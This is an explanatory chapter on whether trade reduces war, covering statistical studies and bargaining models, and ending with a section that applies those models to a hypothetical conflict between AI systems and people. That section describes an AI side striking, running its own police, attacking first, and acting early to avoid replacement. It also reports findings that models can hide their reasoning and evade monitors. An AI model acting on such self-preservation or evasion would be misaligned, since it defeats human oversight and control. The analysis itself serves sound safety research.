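Industrialized countries can often make up for lost trade with an opponent, and trade never stops completely during a war, according to *The Trading Peace*, an online textbook chapter. Russia bought 25.7 percent of Ukraine's exports in 2012 and 9.9 percent in 2016, two years after it took Crimea, but it was still Ukraine's largest trading partner. The remaining trade did not prevent Russia's invasion in 2022.

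Trade can even give a country a reason to attack. VoxEU notes that European states in the age of mercantilism fought one another for control of imperial trade routes. A country that depends on imports may also fight because it expects to lose them. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until 1941, when the American government cut off the supply in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan went to war that December, partly to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies before its reserves ran out. Trade discourages war only while both sides expect it to continue, and neither side can guarantee this.

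### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing countries that trade a lot with each other to those that trade little can make trade look better or worse for peace than it is. Neighbors trade more than distant countries, but they also have more to fight about. In an invented example, 80 of 100 neighboring pairs and 20 of 100 distant pairs trade heavily, and heavy trade lowers the yearly risk of conflict by a third in both groups.

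| | Risk with little trade | Risk with heavy trade |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring pairs | 6% | 4% |
| Distant pairs | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| All pairs together | 1.7% | 3.3% |

In the last row, heavy trade seems to double the risk, because most of the heavy traders are neighbors.

Alliances distort the comparison the other way. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that NATO membership raises trade between two countries by 12 to 27 percent in the long run. Allies also rarely fight each other, so a researcher who ignored alliances would credit trade with some of the peace that alliances bring.

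Conflict also affects trade, sometimes before fighting starts. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, estimate that worsening relations between countries over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. If trade falls because a war is coming, a historian could easily mistake that fall for the cause of the war.

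World totals for trade and conflict are also inconclusive. Trade grew quickly in the late nineteenth century, and the First World War followed. Trade and conflict both fell between the wars. After 1945 trade grew while conflicts became less frequent, but conflict did not clearly decline further when trade grew much faster in the 1990s.

### A long statistical dispute

John Oneal and Bruce Russett set the pattern for later research with a 1997 study of the years after the Second World War. They divided the trade between two countries by the national income of each and used the smaller result as the pair's score. If two countries trade 10 a year and their incomes are 100 and 1,000, the trade is worth 10 percent of income to one and 1 percent to the other, so the pair scores 1 percent. The score measures how much the less dependent country has to lose, because trade restrains that country least.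 They found that pairs with higher scores had fewer disputes.

*Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri 1996) questioned this view. Across 14,341 dyad-years from 1870 to 1938, which included 270 militarized disputes and 14 wars, closer trade ties went with more disputes. Martin and colleagues object that Barbieri did not control for distance, which could make trade look dangerous, as in the example above.

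In 2004 Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other simultaneously. They found that conflict reduced trade but that trade did not reduce conflict. In *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010), Hegre, Oneal and Russett reanalyzed the data from this study and from another that had reached the same conclusion. One study had left out distance when explaining disputes, and the other had not adequately accounted for the countries' size or power. Hegre had already pointed out in *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence?* (2009) that size and distance predict both trade and disputes. Once Hegre and colleagues included these factors, they found that trade did reduce conflict, and that conflict still reduced trade.

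They also argue that if violence harms trade, trade must make violence less likely, unless leaders act irrationally. This argument is less convincing than their statistics. A rational leader without a share in the gains from trade may ignore them, and one who does weigh them may think the prize to be won by violence is worth more.

*The Trading Peace* shows how much the answer can depend on the researcher's choices. It analyzes data from 1950 to 2014 in four ways, each controlling for distance, shared borders and major powers.

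| How the test treats trade | Estimated effect on conflict | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Oneal and Russett's measure | Less conflict | No |
| Any trade compared with none | More conflict | Yes |
| Pairs ranked by their dependence | Slightly more conflict | No |
| Oneal and Russett's measure, with a different model of each pair's history | Less conflict | Yes |

The chapter warns against choosing the last result just because it fits the theory. These tests also leave out alliances and democracy, so they are better evidence that the correlation is fragile than that trade has no effect.

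### Trade with other countries

Two neighbors might become more willing to fight each other if both can trade with the rest of the world. A country that imports food only from its neighbor risks hunger if it attacks that neighbor, but it has less to lose if it buys most of that food elsewhere.

Martin and colleagues built this idea into a model of negotiations between governments with private information. In their model, the probability that a dispute leads to war is

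1 − (P − W)² / (4V²w₁w₂)

where P is what peace is worth to the two countries together, w₁ and w₂ are what each expects from a war on average, W is the sum of those two amounts, and V measures how much each side knows that the other does not. Suppose each country expects 1 from a war and V is 0.1. If peace is worth 2.10 to the two together, a dispute leads to war 75 percent of the time. If trade between them raises this to 2.15 without changing what they expect from a war, the probability falls to 44 percent. Trade with third countries works the other way, because it makes a war between the two less costly relative to peace.

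They tested the model on military conflicts from 1950 to 2000, measuring trade four years before each possible conflict so that the conflict itself was less likely to have affected it. They then estimated how different the risk of conflict between countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

| Trade assumed | Yearly risk of military conflict |
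|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with other countries at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Trade between these neighbors lowered their risk of conflict, but their trade with other countries raised it by more. Overall, the growth of trade increased the risk by about a fifth. The effects were much smaller for countries farther apart, and extremely small beyond 2,000 kilometers.

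Other researchers have had trouble confirming this. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, ran a similar test on data from 1976 to 2014 and found no significant effect of either kind of trade four years later. Both effects did appear when Ito measured trade and disputes in the same year. Martin and colleagues had also used European tariff preferences for poor countries to separate cause from effect. Ito found apparent errors in how their program counted the countries that received these preferences, and got no reliable result after correcting the errors.

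Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun reached the opposite conclusion from Martin and colleagues about trade with third countries. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), reports that openness to world trade also made conflict less likely, especially between distant countries. According to the Cato Institute, their explanation is that other countries prefer peaceful partners and may trade less with a country that fights.

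Much of this disagreement is about whether neutral countries keep trading with a country at war. Suppose a country trades 10 with its rival and 90 with everyone else. By Martin and colleagues' estimates, it would lose 3.8 in trade with the rival during a war and nothing elsewhere. By Glick and Taylor's estimates, it would lose 8.5 with the rival and 10.8 with neutral countries, so expanding its trade with the rest of the world would give it more reason to keep the peace. Glick and Taylor's figures include the two world wars, when neutral trade was unusually dangerous, so they probably overstate the trade lost in a small border war.

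### A test using air transport

To find out whether trade itself reduces conflict, researchers need something that changes trade but has no other connection to war. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, used improvements in air transport between 1962 and 2014. Long-range jets and dedicated cargo planes made trade cheaper, but they helped some pairs of countries far more than others.

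The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq, through the Suez Canal and around to the Persian Gulf, is about 14,000 kilometers, while the direct air route is less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so planes made little difference to them. Feng and colleagues could therefore check whether conflict fell more between countries like Lithuania and Iraq than between countries like Germany and Norway as air transport improved. Geography and the invention of the jet didn't depend on whether two governments were friendly.

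By this method, doubling the trade between two countries makes militarized conflict between them roughly 30 percent less likely. The conflicts that still happen are also less intense, and the governments are less likely to see each other as threatening rivals.

A second test used the opening of Soviet airspace to foreign airlines from 1985. Before then, nearly every flight from Europe to East Asia had to go through Alaska or the Middle East. The shorter routes sharply increased trade between the countries affected, and CSIS reports that this test reproduced the main result. Christopher Meissner co-wrote both the study and the CSIS article.

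Both tests are valid only if air transport affects conflict through trade alone. But planes also carry tourists, students, migrants and diplomats, who might make two countries friendlier even without trade. They carry soldiers too, which could make distant wars easier to fight. If the friendly contact reduces conflict more than the movement of soldiers increases it, the 30 percent estimate overstates the effect of trade. In the Soviet test, relations between the Soviet bloc and the West also improved over the same years, which could itself have reduced conflict between the countries that gained from the shorter routes.

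The estimate also concerns trade that responded to cheaper flights, which probably included a lot of light, valuable goods such as electronics. Trade in iron ore or piped gas and oil might have a different effect. And because the method compares pairs of countries, it can't easily show what would happen if every country doubled its trade at once, as Martin and colleagues worried about. Even so, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of pairs that trade a lot with pairs that trade little, because hostility between two countries can't have increased the sea distance between them.

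### What a 30 percent fall means

A 30 percent reduction matters much more to some countries than to others. The average pair of states since 1816 had a confrontation under way in 0.46 percent of years. If we treat this as a yearly risk, a 30 percent fall would lower it to 0.32 percent, or one fewer confrontation in about 725 years. For neighbors with a risk of 4.46 percent, Martin and colleagues' figure, the same relative fall would prevent about one conflict every 75 years.

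Even with trade, frequent rivals would probably still fight eventually. Two neighbors with a 4.46 percent chance of military conflict each year have a 90 percent chance of at least one conflict in 50 years. If trade cuts the yearly risk by 30 percent, the 50-year chance is still 80 percent. Most of these conflicts would be far short of war, and the estimate doesn't show whether trade reduces the risk of a major war by the same proportion.

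### Governments that can ignore traders

The prospect of losing trade restrains a government only if the people who would lose from it have some influence. Ito therefore looked separately at democracies, authoritarian states and hybrids of the two. Among pairs of democracies, doubling trade was associated with a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in the risk of a dispute, or roughly a tenth of the average risk. Disputes occurred in 1,178 of the 267,344 observations, or 0.44 percent.

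The association was weaker when at least one country was not a democracy, and Ito found no clear association when both were authoritarian. Ito also found that a country was more likely to use force against an opponent with a smaller economy.

Ito's results fit Jackson and Morelli's idea of political bias, since an unelected leader may bear little of the loss that exporters and consumers suffer. But Ito had no equivalent of the air-transport experiment, so something else about democracies could explain the difference. CSIS lists China and Myanmar among the countries where trade reduced the risk of conflict most, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trade restrains only elected governments. But if the researchers applied one average effect to every country, these national figures may reflect only fast growth in trade.

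### Dependence as power

The economist Albert Hirschman saw trade between unequal countries as a source of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the late 1930s, Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria supplied only a percent or two of Germany's imports. Germany could threaten to stop buying without risking much harm to itself, while Bulgaria would have had to find new customers for most of its exports.

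The bargaining model shows how a strong country could capture a weak one's gains from trade. Suppose the strong country would win a war 70 percent of the time, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize and lose the weak country 10 percent. Without trade, both countries would prefer peace to war if the weak one got between 20 and 35 percent of the prize. Now suppose they also have trade that a war would end, worth 2 percent of the prize to the strong country and 10 percent to the weak one. The range becomes 10 to 37 percent. Trade makes a deal easier to find, but it lowers the smallest share the weak country would accept by 10 percentage points and raises the largest share it could get by only 2. If the weak country gets only that smallest share, the strong country has taken everything the weak one gained from trade.

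Dependence can also leave a country worse off than if it had never traded. A small country might gain 20 a year by growing cotton for a large neighbor, but let its wheat fields and mills decay. If the neighbor then stopped buying, the small country would be 10 a year worse off than before the trade began. The neighbor can therefore demand concessions worth up to 30 a year. If it demands 25, the small country will agree and end up 5 a year worse off than before it started trading. The neighbor has then coerced it without threatening to invade.

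Large states have often used this kind of pressure in recent years. In January 2025, President Trump threatened Colombia with 25 percent tariffs after it turned back military planes carrying deported migrants, and Colombia agreed to accept the flights within a day. China has tightened its licensing of rare earth exports since 2023. These metals go into magnets for cars and weapons, and China has a near monopoly on mining and refining them and on making the magnets, according to VoxTalks Economics' *The Safety Paradox*. Punishment can also be less open. A study that Thoenig cites found that countries whose leaders hosted the Dalai Lama sold less to China the following year.

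Economic leverage doesn't always work, though. Russia cut most of its pipeline gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, but European governments kept supporting Ukraine and found other suppliers. Russia's own dependence on European customers didn't stop it from invading, either. In *The Economic Security Dilemma*, Christie and Wigell describe Western policy toward Russia before February 2022 as failed economic appeasement.

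The European Union has since created a legal instrument to deter economic coercion, and Bruegel's *How to de-risk* supports reducing dependence on imported chips and critical raw materials. But a country that makes itself harder to coerce may have less reason to avoid a fight. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, find that America's growing dependence on China over the past thirty years made disputes between them more costly for the United States. Reducing this dependence could let the United States concede less but also make escalation more likely. So if a weak state has kept the peace partly by making concessions, finding other trading partners could improve its terms while increasing its risk of war.

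### Trade that pays for weapons

The gains from trade can also pay for an army. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, explain that a smaller country usually gains more from trade relative to its income, and in one type of model it spends a larger share of the gain on weapons. Suppose a large country spends 50 a year on its army and a small rival spends 10. Trade makes both richer, and each spends 5 more a year on its army. The large country used to spend five times as much as its rival, and now it spends less than four times as much. It is richer, but it could consider itself worse off if it expects to bargain with its rival over something valuable later.

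Trade can reduce arming too. If each country buys goods that the other makes more cheaply, seizing a rival's land or forcing it to arm leaves the rival with less to sell, which raises the price of imports. Two rivals that export the same product to third countries have the opposite incentive, because each would get a better price if the other produced less. The evidence fits both effects. Garfinkel and Syropoulos report that countries spend less on their militaries when trade with rivals is cheaper, but more when trade with friends is cheaper.

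The effect of trade on peace also depends on what the two sides trade. Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, argues that trade stops promoting peace if the weaker state can turn its gains into military power and is not too far behind the stronger one. This creates the same kind of commitment problem that German leaders faced with Russia in 1914.

In Powell's model, two countries can tolerate a shift in power of about 5 percentage points without fighting if a war would destroy a twentieth of what they are competing for. If trade doubles that loss to a tenth, they can tolerate a shift of about 11 points. Selling sneakers might leave the shift at 4 points, so trade makes peace more secure. But if selling microchips raises the shift to 15 points, trade creates a new reason for war.

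Zeng's measurements support the theory, which may help explain why relations between the United States and China worsened as they traded more. Their trade grew more than 100-fold between 1980 and 2010. But the two countries have not fought a war in that time, so trade could have made them more hostile and still helped prevent war.

### What Indian ports had that other towns did not

Trade within a country can also protect a weaker group from a stronger one. The economist Saumitra Jha studied towns in South Asia where Hindus and Muslims had lived together for centuries. In 1026 Mahmud of Ghazni, a Muslim ruler from Afghanistan, sacked the Hindu pilgrimage town of Somnath and killed many of its people. Yet in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple gave some of its land to a Muslim trader so he could settle in the port next door.

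In *Trading for peace*, Jha (2018) explains why a strong group might protect outsiders it could easily rob. In an invented example, a local man can seize goods worth 10 from an outsider at a cost of 4, after which the outsider will leave town. The local man then loses 1 a year if the outsider supplied something nobody else in town can provide, or gains 1 a year if the outsider was a competitor. A patient attacker values each year at 90 percent of the year before, and an impatient one at 50 percent.

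| | Value of attacking to a patient man | Value to an impatient man |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider is a supplier | −3 | +5 |
| Outsider is a competitor | +15 | +7 |

Patience protects the supplier but makes things worse for the competitor, because driving a rival away brings benefits for years. The supplier loses this protection if local people could learn to do the same work or take over the equipment. They would then lose nothing when the outsider left, and the attack would be worth 6 to either man. The same is true if the outsider has nowhere to go and would have to keep supplying the town after the robbery. For this reason, Jha argues that when one country closes its borders to a minority, attacks on that minority can become more likely elsewhere.

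Muslim traders in India's medieval ports met these conditions. Their advantage came from the markets around the pilgrimage to Mecca, a network too large for Hindus to copy and impossible to steal. Almost any Muslim could join a pilgrimage and trade along the way, so the traders competed with one another and local people shared in the gains. In 1528 the Muslim cleric Zayn-ud-din al-Malibari wrote that the rulers of the Malabar ports avoided oppressing Muslims because of their trade, although Muslims made up less than a tenth of the population.

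Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, found that these former ports were about a fifth as prone to Hindu–Muslim riots as similar towns between 1850 and 1950, and half as prone from 1950 to 1995. The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, traits that researchers usually associate with more violence.

Trade on inland routes left no such legacy. Hindus could copy these routes one stage at a time, because long land journeys were easy to split into short ones. In towns where Hindus and Muslims had competed for the favor of Muslim rulers, riots were roughly twice as common as elsewhere.

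Traders could have chosen towns that were already tolerant. To test this, Jha looked at ports that grew up around natural harbors, where shelter from storms mattered more than the character of the residents. These ports had a similar reduction in riots. Ports that later filled with silt and lost their shipping also stayed relatively peaceful, while ports that became active only in modern times did not have fewer riots. So the peace doesn't seem to come from having a harbor or from present-day trade.

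It also outlasted the conditions that produced it, since Muslims had lost their advantage in overseas trade about two centuries before the riots in Jha's data. Jha attributes the lasting difference to local customs and organizations. In the port of Surat, for example, the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, specialized in trades that many Hindus avoided, and they paid for clinics that also served non-Muslims.

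Wealthy minorities without these protections have often fared worse. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled nearly 80,000 South Asians from Uganda, though this badly damaged the country's commerce. A ruler who is paid for protection may also allow occasional attacks to show that the protection is worth buying.

Jha finds that weak groups that can't leave are safer if their work is hard to supervise, as gathering rubber was. In colonial Mexico, Indigenous people produced cochineal, a red dye made from insects. Their Spanish rulers couldn't easily tell whether bad weather or a lack of effort had caused a poor harvest.

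Jha's evidence comes from groups living in the same towns, and their quarrels differ from those between states. It also shows that some stronger parties can copy or seize what others cannot. Local Hindus could not replace the Muslim trading network, but the Portuguese reached India by sea in 1498 with their own ships and used blockades to destroy the trade of several major ports. By the early eighteenth century, Europeans had taken over much of the commerce that had once protected the Muslim traders.

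## Which causes of war and peace would change if the actors were AI systems?

AI systems would differ from people in many more ways than the Portuguese differed from the rulers of India's medieval ports. Even so, *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that people and AGI should be about as likely to avoid catastrophe as other powerful parties with conflicting goals. In nature, according to the essay, such parties usually cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other.

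The bargaining model can help check this, because its predictions depend on a few quantities that AI could change. The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to argue that war between AI and people is a serious danger even if both sides act rationally. Goldstein considers AGI that has goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and has about as much power as people have.

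The AI side could be a single system, many copies of one system, or a group of different systems. Goldstein imagines such a group first going on strike against the companies that employ AI workers, then raising its own taxes and running its own police. AI systems could also fight as rebels inside an existing country, as one side does in most wars today. Some AI systems might work for people during a conflict, and some people might help the AI side, so a model with only two parties may leave out important allies.

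### What would a war cost an AI system?

Unlike a soldier who dies, an AI system that loses a data center may be able to restart from a copy elsewhere. If it cares about its goals rather than any particular copy, it loses little more than the hardware when one copy is destroyed.

Suppose an AI system and a group of people dispute a prize worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning a war. The table shows how the bargaining range depends on their losses from fighting. In the last row, both sides are AI systems.

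| Situation | Loss to the AI system | Loss to its opponent | AI system's share in a deal | Most the opponent could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War hurts both sides badly | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The AI system has backups | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.52 |
| It has backups but needs the power grid | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 to 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Two AI systems, both with backups | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.52 |

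Backups reduce the most that people could keep from 0.70 to 0.52. They also leave less room for error in the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning, which can add up to 1.40 in the first row before a deal becomes impossible, but only to 1.04 in the last. War between two AI systems with backups would waste little, but it could start over a small disagreement about who would win.

An AI system's backups can't run without chips and electricity, though. People still build and run most of the factories and power plants that supply these, so a war that ruined the economy would hurt AI systems too. This reason for restraint would weaken if AI systems could maintain their own supplies.

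War could also become more harmful to people. Goldstein points out that some data centers may be inside cities, where attacking them could kill many residents. Biological and chemical weapons could harm people without affecting their AI opponent. In the model, the only effect of this extra harm is to weaken people's bargaining position. Two AI systems fighting each other might also destroy things that people need, and neither would take this harm into account unless it cared about people or depended on them.

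An AI system's preferences, as well as its hardware, affect whether it fights. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses agents that want to harm their opponents or would rather punish them forever than compromise. Training could encourage such preferences. For example, if training rewards whichever of two agents finishes ahead, an agent gains by giving up 1 point to make its rival lose 3.

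Clifton thinks an agent that loses nothing by fighting is unlikely, but milder spite would still make deals harder to reach. If one side counts each unit its opponent loses as half a unit gained, the bargaining range shrinks by a third.

### Would the two sides know each other's strength?

Goldstein expects AI and people to have unusual difficulty predicting who would win a war between them. No such war has happened, and it might involve fighting over computer networks instead of land. AI systems act much faster than people and can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations, and researchers don't understand their decision-making well. Scores on multiple-choice tests are also little help in predicting who would win a war.

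Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal, because two sides can be equally unsure and agree on the odds. Goldstein adds reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may analyze the same evidence differently from people, both sides may bluff, and some people may find it hard to believe that an AI system could resist them. If people think they are certain to win and the AI system correctly puts its own chance at a half, the estimates add up to 1.5, and no deal is possible even in the first row of the table, where war is most destructive.

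Researchers can measure some of what AI systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates using longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

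These figures are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The horizons are also hard to interpret as a measure of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

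Estimates from ordinary work can be far lower. Faisal describes a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published. For real tasks at the two companies, the horizons at an 80 percent success rate were about 9 and 16 minutes. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. Two sides that relied on different measures could therefore disagree widely about an AI system's strength without either lying.

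AI developers also have reasons to keep secrets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Japan had a similar reason to hide its war plan from Russia in 1904. But METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so even full disclosure might not have shown how large the speedup was.

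Fearon found better evidence for wars over hidden willingness to fight than for wars over hidden strength. People can currently learn something about an AI system's intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before release, says this method is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

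UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. These results suggest that if a future system had hostile intentions, people might find it harder to notice them, though the tests don't show that these models had any of their own.

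One side may also know much more about the other. An AI system could learn a lot about human armies and politics from what people publish, while people might know little about the system's plans. Two AI systems built from the same model might understand each other much better, though each could still hide what hardware it controlled.

### How fast would power shift?

In the model, war can break out when a rising side can't promise to be generous later. Suppose people and an AI system divide a prize worth 1 each year for 20 years, and a war now would give the winner all 20 prizes. People have a 60 percent chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of one prize in the fighting, so war now is worth 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11 to them.

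If people's chance of winning falls by 2 percentage points a year, fighting next year would be worth 0.58 × 19 − 1 = 10.02 to them. The AI system can prevent an attack this year by letting them have 0.98 of this year's prize, and it can prevent later attacks in the same way with smaller shares. But if their chance falls by 10 points in the first year, fighting next year would be worth only 8.5. The AI system would then have to hand over 2.5 this year to make waiting as good as fighting now, but it has only 1 to give, so people would do better to attack immediately.

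Goldstein gives several reasons to expect fast shifts in power. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. AI systems may also speed up progress by helping to build better AI systems. A sudden shift leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach an agreement. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared such a shift. The AI side could also attack first if it expected people to try to stop its rise.

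Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would make them roughly ten times longer after a year. ErnestScribbler found that this rate is more reliable than the horizon estimates, because it changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. At this rate, a horizon estimate that is off by a factor of 2.3 is off by about four months of progress. A developer or government that based its plans on a slightly old estimate could be seriously wrong.

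AI progress may be getting faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

A tenfold increase in task length does not imply a tenfold increase in military power, and the model depends on relative power. If people have loyal AI systems that improve just as quickly, a hostile system's chance of winning might hardly change. Conflict among AI systems could be more sensitive to the speed of improvement. At METR's rate, a system 7.2 months ahead of its rival would have a time horizon four times as long, and the rival might fear that the gap would grow.

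An AI system could also be the declining side in a dispute with people. If it expected its developer to replace it soon with a model that had different goals, it would expect to lose most of its influence by waiting. Rapid progress would then give it a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success.

Some agreements would themselves shift power, as ceding the islands near Leningrad might have done. Goldstein's examples are a right for AI systems to improve themselves and an off-switch that people control. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes easier to defeat in any later dispute, and people who allow self-improvement may later face a stronger opponent. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right would shift some power. But in Fearon's model of repeated concessions, small shifts don't cause war. Gradual self-improvement could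 therefore be peaceful even as people slowly lost their ability to refuse further demands.

### Could AI systems make promises that others can check?

AI would plausibly make some bargains easier. Governments can't prove that they will keep a promise, but an AI system might be able to show another system how it makes decisions. Clifton suggests that AI systems could let rivals inspect copies of them. Two systems could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the earlier two-period example, war broke out because B could not bind itself to give A 0.80 of the second prize. A successor built to enforce that division could solve this problem.

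AI systems could also inspect each other without revealing military secrets. Suppose the Japan and Russia of 1904 had been AI systems. Each could have sent a copy of itself into a sealed computer, where the two copies would study both war plans, report only the odds of victory and then be erased. The originals could have agreed on terms that matched those odds without Russia learning Japan's plan. Clifton notes that if agents can reveal information on such conditions and make binding commitments, an efficient agreement is always available.

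Countries might also use AI to enforce agreements. They have never trusted a world body with enough force to punish a great power, but they might trust an AI system that they had jointly trained and inspected. The checks against cheating wouldn't have to be perfect, but they would have to be much better if the sides had less to lose from war. In the first row of the table, war is worth 0.30 to each side and an even split is worth 0.50, so a side could accept up to a 40 percent risk that cheating would leave it with nothing and still prefer the agreement to war. In the last row, where war is worth 0.48, it could accept a risk of only about 4 percent.

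AI systems might not develop these abilities in time. Clifton warns that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent or build a trustworthy successor. A system racing against a rival might also decide that making itself more transparent would take too long. Some systems may be too complex for anyone to predict their behavior without simulations that need a lot of computing power.

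Binding promises can also cause conflict. Suppose two AI systems have to divide a prize of 1, and each must commit to a demand before learning what the other has done. A firm system demands 0.70, while a modest one accepts as little as 0.30. Two modest systems split the prize equally, a firm system gets 0.70 and leaves a modest one 0.30, and two firm systems fight a war worth 0.20 to each. A system does better on average by being firm if the chance that the other is modest is more than one in three. If both systems believe it is, both commit to 0.70 and fight, even though neither has broken a promise.

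Clifton describes ways to reduce this danger. The systems could agree in advance to bargain again if their commitments clash. A developer could also give an AI system a harmless "surrogate goal", such as preventing others from simulating clouds, and design it to respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against its actual goals. Someone trying to extort the system could then threaten to simulate clouds, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

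Small improvements in credibility could still make matters worse by encouraging agents to make more threats. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) therefore leaves open which technical work on such conflicts would help.

Promises between AI systems and people would probably be harder to trust. Nobody can copy a human government to inspect its intentions, and a developer that promises not to retrain a model can change its mind. People can study an AI system's internal workings, but UK AISI's findings suggest that one of the main sources of evidence about AI systems is getting weaker.

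Better agreements between AI systems might not protect people. Buyers and sellers in the Atlantic slave trade both gained while harming captives who had no say. Two AI systems could likewise avoid a war by dividing resources that people had been using. Even an agreement between governments to hand their weapons to an AI system would reflect which governments were strong when they made it, and those terms could last for a very long time.

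### Limits on fighting that both sides recognize

Two sides that fail to avoid war may still be able to limit it. Goldstein uses a simple game to explain how.

| | Opponent fights a total war | Opponent fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Payoff from limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back alone gets nothing, so holding back is its better choice only if it thinks the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

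Schelling argued that people form such expectations around obvious stopping places, or focal points, like a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Each side expects the other to notice the limit and to retaliate in kind for crossing it.

Goldstein thinks many of these limits would be missing between AI and people. AI systems might have no civilians or cities that people could spare in exchange for the safety of their own. Any system might be able to join the fighting, and distance would offer less protection than it does between human armies. It is also hard to respond in kind if neither side can tell what response would match an attack.

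This argument may overstate the difference. Language models learn from human writing, so they know about the customs that limit war. AI systems also depend on physical data centers, and both sides could agree not to attack these or nearby cities. AI systems that can communicate could propose new limits without guessing. The harder problem may be whether an AI system has any reason to respect the limits it recognizes.

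### Goldstein's remedies and the limit of the model

Goldstein proposes better measurements of AI capabilities, simulations of possible conflicts and more research into how AI systems work. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyze evidence more as people do, so that the two sides would be more likely to agree on the odds. To slow the shift in power, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit AI systems' ability to improve other AI systems. In the 20-year example, cutting people's yearly loss from 10 points to 2 would make peace possible again.

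His remedies for missing limits are meant to make the two sides more alike. Developers could clearly separate civilian from military AI systems, or give AI systems bodies. The two sides could publish lists that match human cities to data centers, so that each side knows what it would lose by attacking. People could also give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that disputes would concern a visible border.

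Goldstein also recommends treating AI systems with more respect and giving them a political role, either within human states or in a democratic state of their own. More trade could also help, which is partly why he and the legal scholar Peter Salib have proposed property and contract rights for AI systems.

Some of these remedies could undermine others. Giving AI systems a territory would make a limited war easier to define, but it would also provide them with a base and shift power toward them. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they can't easily act together against people. But a group that can't act together may also be unable to keep a promise, as Americans found when they negotiated with Native nations whose leaders could not restrain every warrior. A cap on AI capabilities needs its own enforcement, since a developer or country that ignored it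 could gain on its rivals.

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems that are roughly as powerful as people. He says bargaining models do not apply to a vastly stronger system, which would lose as little from conflict as a person does from stepping on an anthill.

By the same arithmetic, both sides could still gain from a deal in that case, but people would get almost nothing. In the earlier example where A had a 99 percent chance of winning, B could keep at most 0.02 of the prize, and a vastly stronger AI system could leave people with even less. The system might decide that a deal over so little isn't worth negotiating.

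How much this limit matters depends on how long AI systems remain in Goldstein's wide "middle" of capabilities. If their power grew even roughly as fast as METR's time horizons, they might pass through that range within a few years, leaving little time to build institutions for bargaining.

### What language models do in simulated crises

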